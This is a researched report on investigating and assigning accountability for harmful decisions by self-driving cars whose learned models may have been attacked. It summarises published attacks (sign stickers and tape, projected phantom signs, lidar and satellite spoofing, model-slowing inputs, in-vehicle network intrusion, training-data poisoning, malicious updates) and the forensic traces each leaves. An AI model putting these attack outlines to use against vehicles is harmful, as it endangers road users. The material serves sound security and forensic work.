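# Transparency and accountability of machine-learning decisions in autonomous vehicles under security attack

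## What do transparency and accountability mean for a self-driving car that has been attacked?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which hardware and software steer, accelerate and brake in place of a driver. Engineers call this hardware and software an automated driving system (ADS) when it performs the whole driving task. Older software followed rules that a programmer wrote, but much of the software in an ADS consists of learned models, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. Learned models sometimes make mistakes on their own, and for most of a decade security researchers have been showing that people can also cause mistakes deliberately. After a harmful decision, somebody has to find out what happened (transparency) and somebody has to answer for it (accountability).

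### A car that does not stop

Suppose a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat runs a stop sign and hits a van, breaking the van driver's wrist. A police officer then finds several stickers on the sign.

An adversarial input is something placed in the scene or the data to make a learned model err, and is one of several kinds of attack on a vehicle's decisions. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists Robust Physical Perturbations among the classical attacks. This method alters a stop sign so that a sign-recognition model classifies it as a speed-limit sign. Dede, Hamon and colleagues gave stickers on a stop sign as a typical example in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report for two EU bodies. They added that such threats had so far been studied only in theory, laboratories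 and controlled environments.

The officer's obvious suspicion may well be wrong. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four production car models (ordinary cars with sign recognition, not robotaxis). Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, the attack had no effect in 28 and worked every time in the other two. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. The attacks seem to have failed partly because many production systems store a detected sign until the car has passed it. A hiding attack then has to succeed at every moment of the approach when the camera could detect the sign.

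The same design helps an attacker who wants a false sign to appear, since one false detection is enough. That fits *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), in which production cars displayed the wrong sign in 97% of drives past altered signs. One of the cars in that study had no stop-sign detection, so if a car like that ran the junction, the stickers would not have been the cause.

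An investigator therefore has to establish separately what the car's software registered at the junction (a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or nothing), why the car drove on given what it registered, whether anyone interfered, and whether the interference made a difference. Fault attribution means finding what caused the wrong decision. Attacker identification means finding who put the stickers there, which is mostly ordinary police work and can succeed while the cause stays unknown, for example when a teenager confesses but nobody can show that the stickers affected the car's decision. The question of who must answer for the decision may have to be settled before any of the others.

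A self-driving car may drive on for reasons other than what it registered, as happened in a case with no known attacker. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, the vehicle then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the robotaxi passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Someone who had only the video of the car's path would probably blame its perception software, but the record of the exchange points to the agent, and perhaps to whoever designed the prompt.

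### Who was driving

How much this concerns the person in the car depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels: no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full automation (5). Only systems at levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS). *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) explains that at level 3 the driver may do something else but has to be ready to take over. At levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car needs to be ready to take over.

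Under the standard, a car's level in a crash depends on which feature was engaged at the time, so the same car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 4 in a car park. The standard also assigns roles by the system's design, regardless of what people actually do, so a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed is still the driver. In a level 2 car, the person behind the wheel should therefore have stopped at the sign, because people can usually recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it, but the robotaxi had no one in that role.

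### From the camera to the brakes

Engineers usually describe driving as a chain of tasks, and an ADS with a separate part for each task is called modular. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and other sensors supply the raw data. Perception turns the data into a list of what is around the car, such as lane markings, a van or a sign. Localisation uses satellite positioning, and often a detailed map, to work out where the car is. Prediction estimates where the van will be in a few seconds. Planning chooses a route, and a path and speed along it. Control turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands. The boundaries between tasks vary between descriptions. For example, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) lists four stages, without a separate one for prediction.

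A fault at any point in this chain could have sent the robotaxi through the junction. Perception may have missed the stop sign or misclassified it. Localisation may have placed the car ten metres ahead of its true position, past the stop line. Planning may have received a correct report of the sign and still chosen a path across the junction. Control may have received the command to brake and failed to carry it out. A bystander could not tell these faults apart. In a modular system, an investigator can at least check what each part passed to the next, if the vehicle stored it.

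Signs are also difficult for a car to cross-check between sensors. If the camera software misses a van, lidar and radar may still detect it. But lidar does not detect colour, as Dede and colleagues note in their comparison of sensors, so the system relies almost entirely on the cameras for the red and the lettering of a stop sign. A map that marks the junction would be a better check than a second sensor.

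An end-to-end model removes the hand-overs by using one learned model to turn sensor data into a path or a driving command. The layers in between contain only numbers, and no particular number has to stand for "stop sign". Developers can also train the model to list the objects it detects, but nothing guarantees that the path depended on that list. So whether the robotaxi detected the sign may have no clear answer, even for the people who built it.

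### Parameters without reasons

Suppose a programmer wrote the braking rule in the robotaxi's planning software. If the perception system reports a stop sign at distance *d* and the car's speed is *v*, the rule sets a deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, which brings the car to rest exactly at the sign. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and 40 metres, that is about 2.4 m/s², a firm but ordinary stop. An investigator can read this rule, put in the speed and distance from the day of the crash, and work out on paper what the car should have done. She can also find the rule's faults. At the same speed with the sign only 3 metres away, the rule gives 32 m/s², about three times what tyres can deliver, so a car that detects the sign that late will not stop in time.

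But the rule begins with "if perception reports a stop sign", and that report comes from a learned model. In outline, the model is a function, *y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the camera image, *y* is a set of scores, one for each type of sign, and *θ* is the parameters, commonly millions of numbers. In training, an algorithm adjusts *θ* to make the scores match the correct labels on a large collection of example images as closely as possible, without anyone writing a definition of a stop sign.

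With full access, the investigator can print out every number in *θ*. She can run the stored image through the model again and get the same scores, say 0.31 for a stop sign and 0.58 for a speed limit. This gives her a complete specification of the computation but no reason for its result. Nothing in the parameters states whether the sticker in the lower corner caused the speed limit to score higher.

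Kuznietsov and colleagues attribute the opacity of neural networks to their size and high level of abstraction. People could often follow the reasoning of early AI systems because it used explicit symbols, but a neural network transforms its input through parameters that can't be read this way. The same review mentions a dispute over whether good performance has to reduce transparency. Dede and colleagues add that developers build these models largely by engineering practice, with few theoretical guarantees about how the models will behave.

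The investigator can still test the model by photographing the sign with and without the stickers and comparing the scores, which would teach her more than reading *θ*. But because the model is opaque, many causes remain possible. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists design flaws, biased training data, unforeseen interactions and user misuse as causes that are hard to tell apart when a black-box model fails, and an attack is another possible cause.

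### Five words that people mix up

Transparency is the extent to which outsiders can find out how a system works and what it did in a given case. An explanation is an account of why the system made a decision, in terms a person can follow. Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back to the data, components and processes behind it. Accountability is a named party's duty to explain a decision, submit to scrutiny and bear the consequences. Liability, the part of accountability that lawyers mostly deal with, is the legal duty to compensate for harm.

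Usage in the literature is looser than this. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), for instance, describes accountability largely as the requirement that actions be traceable to components or processes. It also points out that accountability is always owed to someone, which the tidier definition can hide. A log file that satisfies an engineer may be useless to the van's driver, who wants to know who will pay, and to a regulator, who wants to know whether the other cars in the fleet will do the same thing tomorrow.

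Any of the five can exist without the others. The robotaxi's developer could publish its code, its parameters and every log from that day, and there might still be nobody with a duty to respond to what outsiders found. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, cites earlier work for the point that transparency alone does not establish answerability. It proposes recording each safety decision, including decisions to let things proceed, with the responsibility for it, the governing policy, the evidence and the outcome. Such a record would suit the stop-sign case, because the harmful decision there was not to brake, and a log of interventions alone would be blank.

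A decision can be traceable without being explained. For example, a log may link a missing brake command to a low detection score, and that score to one camera frame, without showing why the score was low. The chain can also break without an attack. In a simulation of 500 decision cycles, *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) found 7 in which the full chain back to the sensor data was incomplete, because links became corrupted when the software merged sensor data or because of errors in the timing of writes. The simulation is weak evidence of how often this happens on the road, but it gives a reason not to treat a gap in the record as proof of tampering.

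Waymo explained its cars' school-bus violations without being very transparent. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said it had found a software issue that contributed to incidents in which its cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then kept going. The explanation is easy to understand, but without the software, outsiders could test it only by watching what the cars did next. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations came after the date Waymo gave for finishing the fix. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, then opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to establish whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

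The January incident in Austin also shows that accountability differs from liability. A federal body investigated even though no crash occurred and there was no injury to compensate. Conversely, an insurer could pay the van driver's medical bills within weeks, while the cause was still unknown.

### Who may have to answer

The stop-sign case has at least eight candidates, and each would face different questions.

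| Party | What an investigator would ask |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Did the brakes, wiring and sensor mountings work as they should? |
| ADS developer | Had it tested its models on damaged or altered signs, and what did it do with the results? |
| Supplier | Did the fault arrive with a camera, a chip or a ready-trained model? |
| Fleet operator | Had it installed the current software, and did it know of earlier incidents? |
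| Owner | Did it maintain the car and leave the sensors unmodified? |
| Remote operator | Did a person send an instruction at the junction, and what could that person see? |
| Road authority | How long had the stickers been on the sign, and had anyone reported them? |
| Attacker | Who was it, and what did they intend? |

One firm may fill several of these roles, or they may be spread across many firms. *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) describes a federal inquiry into 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas. The driving system came from Avride, a subsidiary of Nebius and a partner of Uber, and one of the cars was a Hyundai. Human safety monitors were supervising, and the official reports noted an attempt to intervene in only one crash. Tracing responsibility could therefore involve four companies and a safety monitor, even before considering suppliers or road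 signs.

The table does not include the passenger in the back of a robotaxi. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a response to new UN rules by the FIA, the federation of motoring clubs, argues that responsibility should not shift to the user while the system is driving. Laws on this point differ between countries.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, write that the machine vendor, algorithm provider, operator, insurer and regulator of automated factories and warehouses all have reason to blame one another. They are proposing their own audit system as the solution, so they have some interest in overstating the problem, but the description fits robotaxis well enough. Atakishiyev and colleagues relay two terms for what can follow: a responsibility gap, when nobody can settle whether the system or a human caused the accident, and a liability gap, when it is unclear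 who should compensate the injured.

An attacker can widen both gaps. The person who put stickers on a stop sign is at fault on any view, but may never be found or may have no money, and everyone else in the table can now blame the attacker. Even if that person is found, it is still unclear whether the developer should have expected the stickers, since so many experiments with them have been published.

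## Which attacks can change a vehicle's decision, and what traces do they leave?

The evidence an investigator can hope to find depends mostly on where the attack entered: the physical scene, the sensor signal, the vehicle's internal network, the training data or the server that sends out updates. The stickers on the stop sign would still be there when the police officer arrived. An attacker who used a projector or a radio transmitter could have left with the equipment, and one who altered the robotaxi's software might never have been at the junction.

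### Five scenarios from 2021

In a report for ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and the Joint Research Centre (the European Commission's science service), Dede and colleagues describe five hypothetical attacks, which correspond fairly well to the five entry points. They rate how easy each attack would be to detect and how far its effects would spread to other vehicles.

| Scenario | Entry point | Ease of detection | Spread |
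|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters road signs or lane markings | Physical scene | Easy to hard, depending on the alteration | Low |
| Someone jams sensors and communications or sends false satellite-positioning signals | Sensor signal | Medium | High |
| An intruder changes the data that planning relies on | In-vehicle network | Difficult | High |
| Planted images mislead the training of a sign-recognition model | Training data | Easy to difficult | Medium |
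| The manufacturer's servers send out altered AI software | Update server | Medium | High |

These are expert judgements about imagined cases, and they aren't entirely consistent. For example, jamming and spoofing are rated "medium", but the accompanying text says such attacks are typically hard to detect.

The ratings also mostly concern noticing an attack while it is happening, rather than proving it later. Stickers that no passer-by notices might still be on the sign when an investigator arrives. A receiver might easily detect ten seconds of jamming, but there would be no trace of it afterwards unless the vehicle saved the readings.

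### Tape, stickers and projected light

Attacks through the physical scene exploit how a learned model separates categories. A small change in the right place can make the model classify an image differently while a person still sees the same thing. Dede and colleagues show a digital example in which faint noise made a model classify a school bus as guacamole, with a score of 0.98. This is harder to achieve on a real road because changes in light, viewing angle and motion blur weaken the effect.

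In one of the simplest road demonstrations, researchers used only black tape to slightly lengthen the middle line of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read the limit as 85 mph. According to the report, this deceived Tesla cars into accelerating well past the speed limit.

After a crash at such a sign, an investigator might find the tape, perhaps with fingerprints on it. She could also compare the camera image with the speed limit the car stored. Images from other cars that passed the sign might show when the tape appeared. But a road crew can restore an altered sign within hours, and would probably throw the tape away.

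Another team used a portable projector on a drone to show a fake sign to Mobileye, a camera-based driver-assistance system, which took it for a real one. Once the drone had left, the only trace would have been in recorded images, whereas a sticker on the lens would travel with the car. Attacks through the same entry point can therefore leave very different amounts of evidence.

Only some published results of this kind involved a moving car. Tencent's Keen Security Lab found that stickers on the road could produce false lanes in a Tesla's lane detection, but did not show this in real driving conditions. Other researchers placed altered speed-limit signs around a track, where a commercial car's recognition system misread them and the car behaved unexpectedly.

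Dede and colleagues trained a sign-recognition model on German road images and then tested an attack on it. A sticker-like change made the model report a "keep right" sign as "priority road", although it still located the sign correctly. They edited the images digitally, so the result shows a weakness in the model but little about how the attack would work on real roads. The vehicle's log may not help much in detecting such an error, because "priority road" is an ordinary report and only the stored image would show that it was wrong.

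### False signals to a sensor

A lidar sensor can register an attacker's laser pulses as echoes of its own. It may then record points where there is nothing, or miss points that should be there.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks from 2015 to 2025. In one case they work through, an attacker fakes a vehicle ahead to make the car brake for no reason. Researchers have demonstrated this on certain lidar hardware, but attackers can inject only a limited number of false points, from a narrow range of angles, and newer sensors have protections. Faking an object less than 5 metres away is still difficult against modern equipment.

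According to the review, a moving fake object at medium range is more practical. If it persists over many frames, the prediction software may calculate that it is about to enter the vehicle's path, and the planner may brake hard. The review also stresses that success against one component does not guarantee harm on the road, a warning that applies to the whole literature. It does not cover end-to-end models or attacks over a network.

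The best trace would be a disagreement between sensors. The raw lidar data would contain a cluster of points for the fake vehicle, while the camera images from the same moment showed an empty road. This would be good evidence that the lidar data were wrong, though not that anyone had falsified them. If the car had kept only its final list of objects, the fake would look like any other vehicle.

A spoofer's false satellite-positioning signals overpower the weak genuine ones, so the receiver may register more power than it should. Dede and colleagues list power measurements among the countermeasures. A position that jumps sideways while the wheel sensors indicate straight driving would be another clue. Nearby phones and vehicles may also have received the false signals, and the attacker would not have access to their records.

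### A model that answers too late

*Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack meant to make a learned model take longer to run, whereas most experiments try to change what the model reports. The attack targets Pix2Seq, a model that lists the objects in an image as a series of symbols and stops when it produces an end symbol. Altering the input makes the end symbol less likely, so the model keeps computing.

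In the tests, processing time rose from about 0.1 seconds to 3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds and about 42 metres in 3 seconds. If the robotaxi's camera had captured the stop sign from 40 metres away, the car would have passed the sign before the model finished processing the image, even if the model then reported the sign correctly.

The authors conclude that the delay can endanger both the vehicle and other traffic, but they tested the attack under favourable conditions: they ran it in the CARLA driving simulator, assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the model, and switched off emergency collision avoidance in the surrounding vehicles. The manuscript dates from August 2023, although it appeared in 2025. The attack works by suppressing the end symbol, so it would not carry over directly to a model that doesn't build its answer symbol by symbol. Other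 designs can still be slowed, however. An earlier attack cited in the paper, SlowLiDAR, increased the delay of a lidar-based detector by more than 3,000%.

An investigator who compared only the image with the model's answer could miss an attack that delays the answer. The trace is the time between the image and the answer, which she can measure only if the vehicle recorded when each occurred. An overheated processor could cause the same delay, so she could run the stored image through the same model on a computer that works properly. If the model is slow on that image every time, the input caused the delay, though she would still have to determine whether someone designed it to do so.

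### Inside the vehicle's network

A car's computers exchange messages over internal networks. One of these networks, the CAN bus, connects systems such as the brakes, steering and accelerator. Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025) describes it as a route attackers can use to move deeper into a vehicle once inside.

In the best-known demonstration, in 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee's steering and brakes through its Uconnect multimedia system. The attack did not involve learned models. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles afterwards, according to Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy*.

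The 2021 scenario adds a learned model to this kind of break-in. The intruder gets in through the computer behind the dashboard screen and slightly changes perception's description of the surroundings, so the decision-making model chooses the wrong behaviour. Dede and colleagues rate this as difficult to detect, partly because someone inside the network can control the changes finely. Cruder changes would be easier to catch. In a second experiment on the sign model, altering the image data directly produced more than 100 detections in a scene with two signs, which would stand out in any log.

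If each module kept its own log, an investigator could compare the data sent by the perception module with the data received by the planning module. The dashboard computer might hold entries from the break-in, and the mobile network operator might have a record of the connection. The operator's record is the only one the intruder could not have reached from inside the car, so it deserves special attention.

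*Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (Simon, Hammi and colleagues, 2026) examines the operating systems that run in new cars. According to Help Net Security's *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard* (2026), the team attacked SOME/IP, a protocol that a car's programs use to find one another's services. The attack knocked a service offline on Red Hat's in-vehicle system and on Tesla's software, but failed on Android Automotive, probably because Android changes its port numbers. The researchers ran everything in software containers on a lab bench, without the manufacturers' own kernels or hardware protections. The tests therefore showed a weakness in Tesla's software but did not demonstrate an attack on an actual Tesla.

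An attack on a complete vehicle, the BYD Shark 6, got less far than the one on the Jeep. Fortify Labs obtained the vehicle's location and data on phone calls made in it, and remotely operated its headlights and wipers, according to Focus.ua's *Программное обеспечение автомобилей имеет сотни уязвимостей*. Losing the headlights at night could cause a crash, but the article mentions no control over steering or brakes.

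### Training data

Poisoning happens before the drive, often long before. In the 2021 scenario, cars send the manufacturer images that were hard for their models to classify, and staff label them for the next round of training. An attacker plants signs that look like stop signs but read "SHOP". Staff correctly label these as signs that don't require a stop, and the updated model learns not to stop for them. Later the attacker makes a real stop sign look like the planted ones so that cars will drive past it.

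The attack in this scenario is hard to investigate because everyone at the manufacturer has done their job properly. Dede and colleagues think a robust check of incoming images would catch it easily, but that it could be difficult to find in the finished model. The crashed car's log would show a model working as trained. The useful evidence would be in the manufacturer's data store: the planted images, where and when cars recorded them, who labelled them and which version of the model used them. A cluster of "SHOP" signs from one town in one week would be suspicious.

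A developer may also have obtained the model from somebody else. Dede and colleagues note that pre-trained models circulate online without any guarantee of origin, so a stranger may hold the training records, or the records may no longer exist. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds that compromised software dependencies and malicious open-source packages can introduce faults before the vehicle is built.

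The sign scenario is hypothetical, but researchers have also studied data poisoning against systems that detect cyberattacks on connected vehicles. The University of Reading's *New defence system for transport smart tech could save lives* cites a 2025 journal paper on this, *LFD-IDS*. If an attacker has poisoned the detector, a log without alarms is poor evidence that no attack happened.

### The update server

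Manufacturers can replace a car's software over the internet. In the last of the 2021 scenarios, an outsider or an employee uses the manufacturer's servers to send out a model that no longer recognises pedestrians. The cars install it because it comes from a trusted server, and a whole fleet becomes dangerous at once.

This attack should leave more evidence than any other. Each affected car would hold a copy of the altered software, which an investigator could compare with the developers' approved version. The servers should have records of who logged in and who released the update, and Dede and colleagues note that logging can help identify the attack's source. The obvious emergency response is to send every car a clean version, but this would overwrite the altered copies, so someone would first have to preserve a few cars, or at least their memory.

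In December 2024, researchers revealed that location data for around 800,000 Volkswagen Group vehicles had been accessible online. New Atlas' *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* attributes the exposure to unsecured cloud credentials used by a third-party vendor, and reports that the problem was fixed before any known malicious use. The incident did not involve an update, and being able to read a car's location is very different from being able to change its software. But it shows how exposed the servers around a car can be, and that the relevant access logs may belong to a supplier the crash investigator doesn't know about.

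### Where the reported weaknesses are

Most of the flaws that people report in automotive software are more ordinary than the adversarial stickers that get a lot of attention from researchers. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology reviewed 413 reported vulnerabilities from January 2022 to September 2024 in a study published in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026.

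External applications (mobile apps, web apps and cloud services) accounted for 36.2% of the vulnerabilities, or about 150. Software built into the vehicle accounted for 23.5%, according to Centrum.cz. Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* reports that the external share had nearly tripled since the earlier period, and that about 45% of the flaws were rated high severity. New Atlas reports that another 16% were critical, compared with 5% in an earlier study. Many were already familiar from web security, including a well-known way of manipulating a website's database.

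The team also scanned 20 open-source projects related to automotive software and found 827 vulnerable libraries of reusable code. Some of these libraries appeared in several projects, so one flaw may affect several systems.

These numbers don't measure how many cars have been hacked. According to Market Business News, an attacker needs the right conditions and access to exploit a flaw, and the number of reports depends on where people look. For example, Help Net Security reports that Simon and colleagues counted 1,203 known flaws in the operating system Automotive Grade Linux and eight in the leaner Eclipse S-CORE, partly because the Linux system contains more software and more people examine it.

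The study probably also contains little about stickers and false lidar points, because databases of software flaws are organized by product and version, and a model's tendency to misread a taped sign doesn't fit neatly into them. The 413 cases do suggest that an investigator who examines only the car will often miss the first break-in, which may have happened in an app or a cloud account.

### Attacks outside research

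There is much less evidence of actual exploitation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Only 17 automotive-related flaws from the period of Basu's study were in it, according to Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*, and most of the flaws in the study did not appear in any of the exploitation records the team checked. Even those 17 are not proof that anyone attacked a moving car, because cars share components with phones and office computers, and attackers may have used the flaws there.

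Dede and colleagues observed in February 2021 that AI-specific threats had not left the research stage. Researchers also carried out the later tests of altered signs on production cars, as well as the attacks involving the taped sign, the projected sign, the Jeep and the BYD. None of these was a confirmed malicious attack on the learned model of a self-driving car in service.

That offers little reassurance, because a projected sign that nobody recorded would probably enter the statistics as a perception error, and so would a false lidar point that the car deleted a minute later. The attacks that leave the most evidence are the most likely to be confirmed, even if other attacks are more common.

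### What an investigator could still find

The durations in the table follow from how each attack works, but in practice they also depend on how much data the vehicle and the companies keep.

| Entry point | Trace | Where the trace lies | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene: tape or stickers | The altered object and images of it | At the roadside or on the car's camera; in recordings from passing vehicles | The object until someone cleans or replaces it, possibly within hours; images until deletion |
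| Physical scene: projected light | Images of a sign that is not there | In recordings from the car and its surroundings | The projection ends with the attack; images until deletion |
| Scene or camera input that delays the model | A long gap between image and answer | In the vehicle's processing log, if it stores both times | Until the vehicle overwrites the log |
| Sensor signal | Readings that conflict with other sensors, or unusual signal power | In raw sensor data; sometimes in other receivers nearby | The signal ends with the attack; raw data may last only briefly |
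| In-vehicle network | Differences between sent and received messages; a record of the remote connection | In the vehicle's computers; with the mobile network operator | In the vehicle until overwriting or deletion by the intruder; otherwise as long as the operator keeps records |
| Training data | Planted images, labels and training records | With the manufacturer, a labelling contractor or a model supplier | Possibly years, if the company keeps old datasets |
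| Update server | Altered software, log-ins and release records | In every updated vehicle and on the manufacturer's servers | In vehicles until the next update; on servers as long as the company keeps logs |

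## Why is it hard to tell an attack from an ordinary error of a learned model?

Learned models make harmful mistakes even when nobody interferes with them, so the traces in the table above can't alone establish what caused a crash. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI systems after incidents, uses "benign but harmful behavior" as its null hypothesis, meaning that the model worked as built and produced a harmful output without being attacked. To reject that hypothesis for the robotaxi, an investigator would need evidence that an ordinary mistake would be unlikely to leave.

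### No faulty line of code

When ordinary software fails, a programmer can often trace the failure to a faulty line of code and find out who wrote or changed it. If an intruder had altered the robotaxi's braking rule, the altered line would be evidence of the attack. A learned model has no line of code about stickers, and the car can do something dangerous even when the code around the model is correct.

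*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from simulation. LAV, an open-source ADS that won a driving competition in 2021, stopped without warning in a roundabout because of a red truck ahead. One of LAV's learned models estimates from camera images how likely it is that the car should brake, and a line of ordinary code applies the brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. The truck shared some features with a red traffic light, and the estimate rose to about 0.2. The car drove on normally when the researchers either removed the truck or raised the threshold to 0.5.

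The cause could therefore be the truck, the threshold or the model. Feng and colleagues attribute the error to the threshold, which is sensible for a developer because she can change it. But a higher threshold might make the car slower to brake for real red lights, and the threshold doesn't explain why the model gave this truck a score of 0.2 instead of 0.02. If somebody had painted a truck so that this model mistook it for a traffic light, the code and the parameters would have been the same.

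### The stop sign on the billboard

In April 2021 Tesla owner Andy Weedman reported that his Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road with no stop sign while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Nobody had attacked the car. According to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*, the cause was a roadside billboard that showed a stop sign beside an enormous police officer to remind drivers to stop for school buses.

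Two months earlier, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) had presented a deliberate version of the same thing in *Demo*. They inserted a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and played it on a 42-inch television on a campus road. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The car treated the sign as real even though its depth sensors' readings conflicted with the camera's. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* reports that 0.42 seconds was enough to trick the car reliably.

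A record of speed and braking would look much the same after an attack as after an ordinary error. Weedman could keep driving past until he noticed the billboard, which took him a few drives, according to the post that Futurism reproduced. A driver who went back after the researchers' attack would probably have found an advertisement for hamburgers. But whether an error recurs isn't a reliable test, because a speed-limit sign altered with tape can cause errors every day for a week, and low sun may cause an ordinary error only once.

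OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020) records a misreading similar to the billboard case, which Burger King turned into a marketing campaign. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) used image generation to look for rare failures of a vehicle detector. It found that roadside trees and signs often led to false detections, while fog and rain tended to cause missed ones. The team guided its image generator with adversarial methods, so even a scene that looks innocent may be the result of someone's search for images that make the detector fail.

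Correcting this kind of error can cause another. Jalopnik points out that a car trained to ignore stop signs on billboards might miss a real one standing in front of a billboard. If someone had put up Weedman's billboard to stop Teslas, it would have been an attack, but the car's data would have been the same.

### Errors that change form

A test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, with no attacker involved. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), drawing on the NTSB's investigation, reports that the perception system detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the collision but kept switching its classification among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", so neither prediction nor planning could produce a reasonable way to avoid the collision. Someone who examined only the planner would have found no usable plan, although the trouble had started in perception.

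Zhang and colleagues deliberately produced a similar failure in recorded driving data by switching the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracking software discarded the car's track and its history, and the prediction software no longer had a forecast for a real vehicle.

In another of their experiments, lidar data that arrived one second late made a combined camera and lidar detector miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. When they shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, the prediction software forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car, although perception and tracking were working correctly. The team introduced all these errors directly into the software, so the experiments show how errors spread but not how easily an attacker could cause them on a road.

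Ordinary bugs also spread across components. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software, where a failure often involved several components even though programmers could fix the bug by changing a single file.

An error may reach the planner with nothing to identify its source. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction, in 9,661 of which the driving software received false information about its surroundings. The simulations could leave out the sensors and learned models because the planner receives only their output. Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles and delays all raised the odds of a collision. The paper also notes that quite different attacks can produce the same false, missing or misplaced objects, and that accidents can too. In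 one of its examples, an insect on a rear camera appeared as a giant fly in the software's view of the surroundings.

### The System Error Propagation Graph

Zhang and colleagues traced how a false signal leads to a swerve or a collision by drawing a System Error Propagation Graph for each attack paper they reviewed. Each node in the graph stands for an attack, an error in a component, or a physical result such as hard braking. Arrows between nodes give the conditions under which an error spreads, for example that the car gives lidar data more weight than camera data when it combines the two.

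The nodes also have ratings, including how precisely the attacker controls the error, how consistently it lasts from frame to frame (continuity), how large it is and how far from the car it appears. Two experts built each graph separately from shared rules and then settled their differences. One rule limits an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames to a medium rating for continuity at most, but another lets tracking software raise that rating to high because it follows an object across frames.

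For the fake vehicle described in the previous section, the graph has two paths to hard braking. The shorter path goes directly from detection to planning, and the longer, more practical one goes through tracking and prediction.

Most of the review's eight findings concern what stops an attack. Combining sensors makes attacks on a single sensor much harder, yet researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against combined sensors. Attacks lose precision in real surroundings, many have to last for several frames, and a false object usually has to be close to matter. Tests on simplified systems can also mislead. For example, an attack that depends on a false forecast for a parked car would fail on Apollo, Baidu's open-source ADS, because Apollo makes no forecast for parked cars. Delays and misread signs cause harm only in particular situations. The other two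 findings concern what helps an attacker. Tracking and prediction can amplify small errors, and an error in localisation can affect detection, prediction and planning.

An investigator has to follow the graphs' arrows backwards from the crash, and each effect can have several possible causes. In the review's table of attacks, braking can result from a printed patch, strong light, laser pulses, false radar signals or a physical object near the road. The lowest rating for the size of an error includes errors that are indistinguishable from harmless faults. The graphs also start only from attacks, so anyone who wanted to compare an attack with an ordinary error would have to add starting points such as sun glare, billboards and loose cables, and then estimate how often each occurs.

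In the pilot study of the graph, fifteen experts in vehicle security each rated the graph of a paper they had written or knew well, across 13 attack categories. At least 90% called the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six measures, but only 8 of the 15 (53%) approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. This is reasonable evidence that the graphs describe the papers faithfully. However, nobody in the study used a graph to work out the cause of a crash, and uncertainty is the part an investigator would need most for that.

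### Runs that nobody can repeat

Running one stored image through the model again is easy, but repeating a whole drive is much harder because, as Feng and colleagues explain, other vehicles and pedestrians interact with the car. If the robotaxi brakes a tenth of a second later in the reconstruction, the van's driver may react differently, and the camera images after that no longer match those from the original drive.

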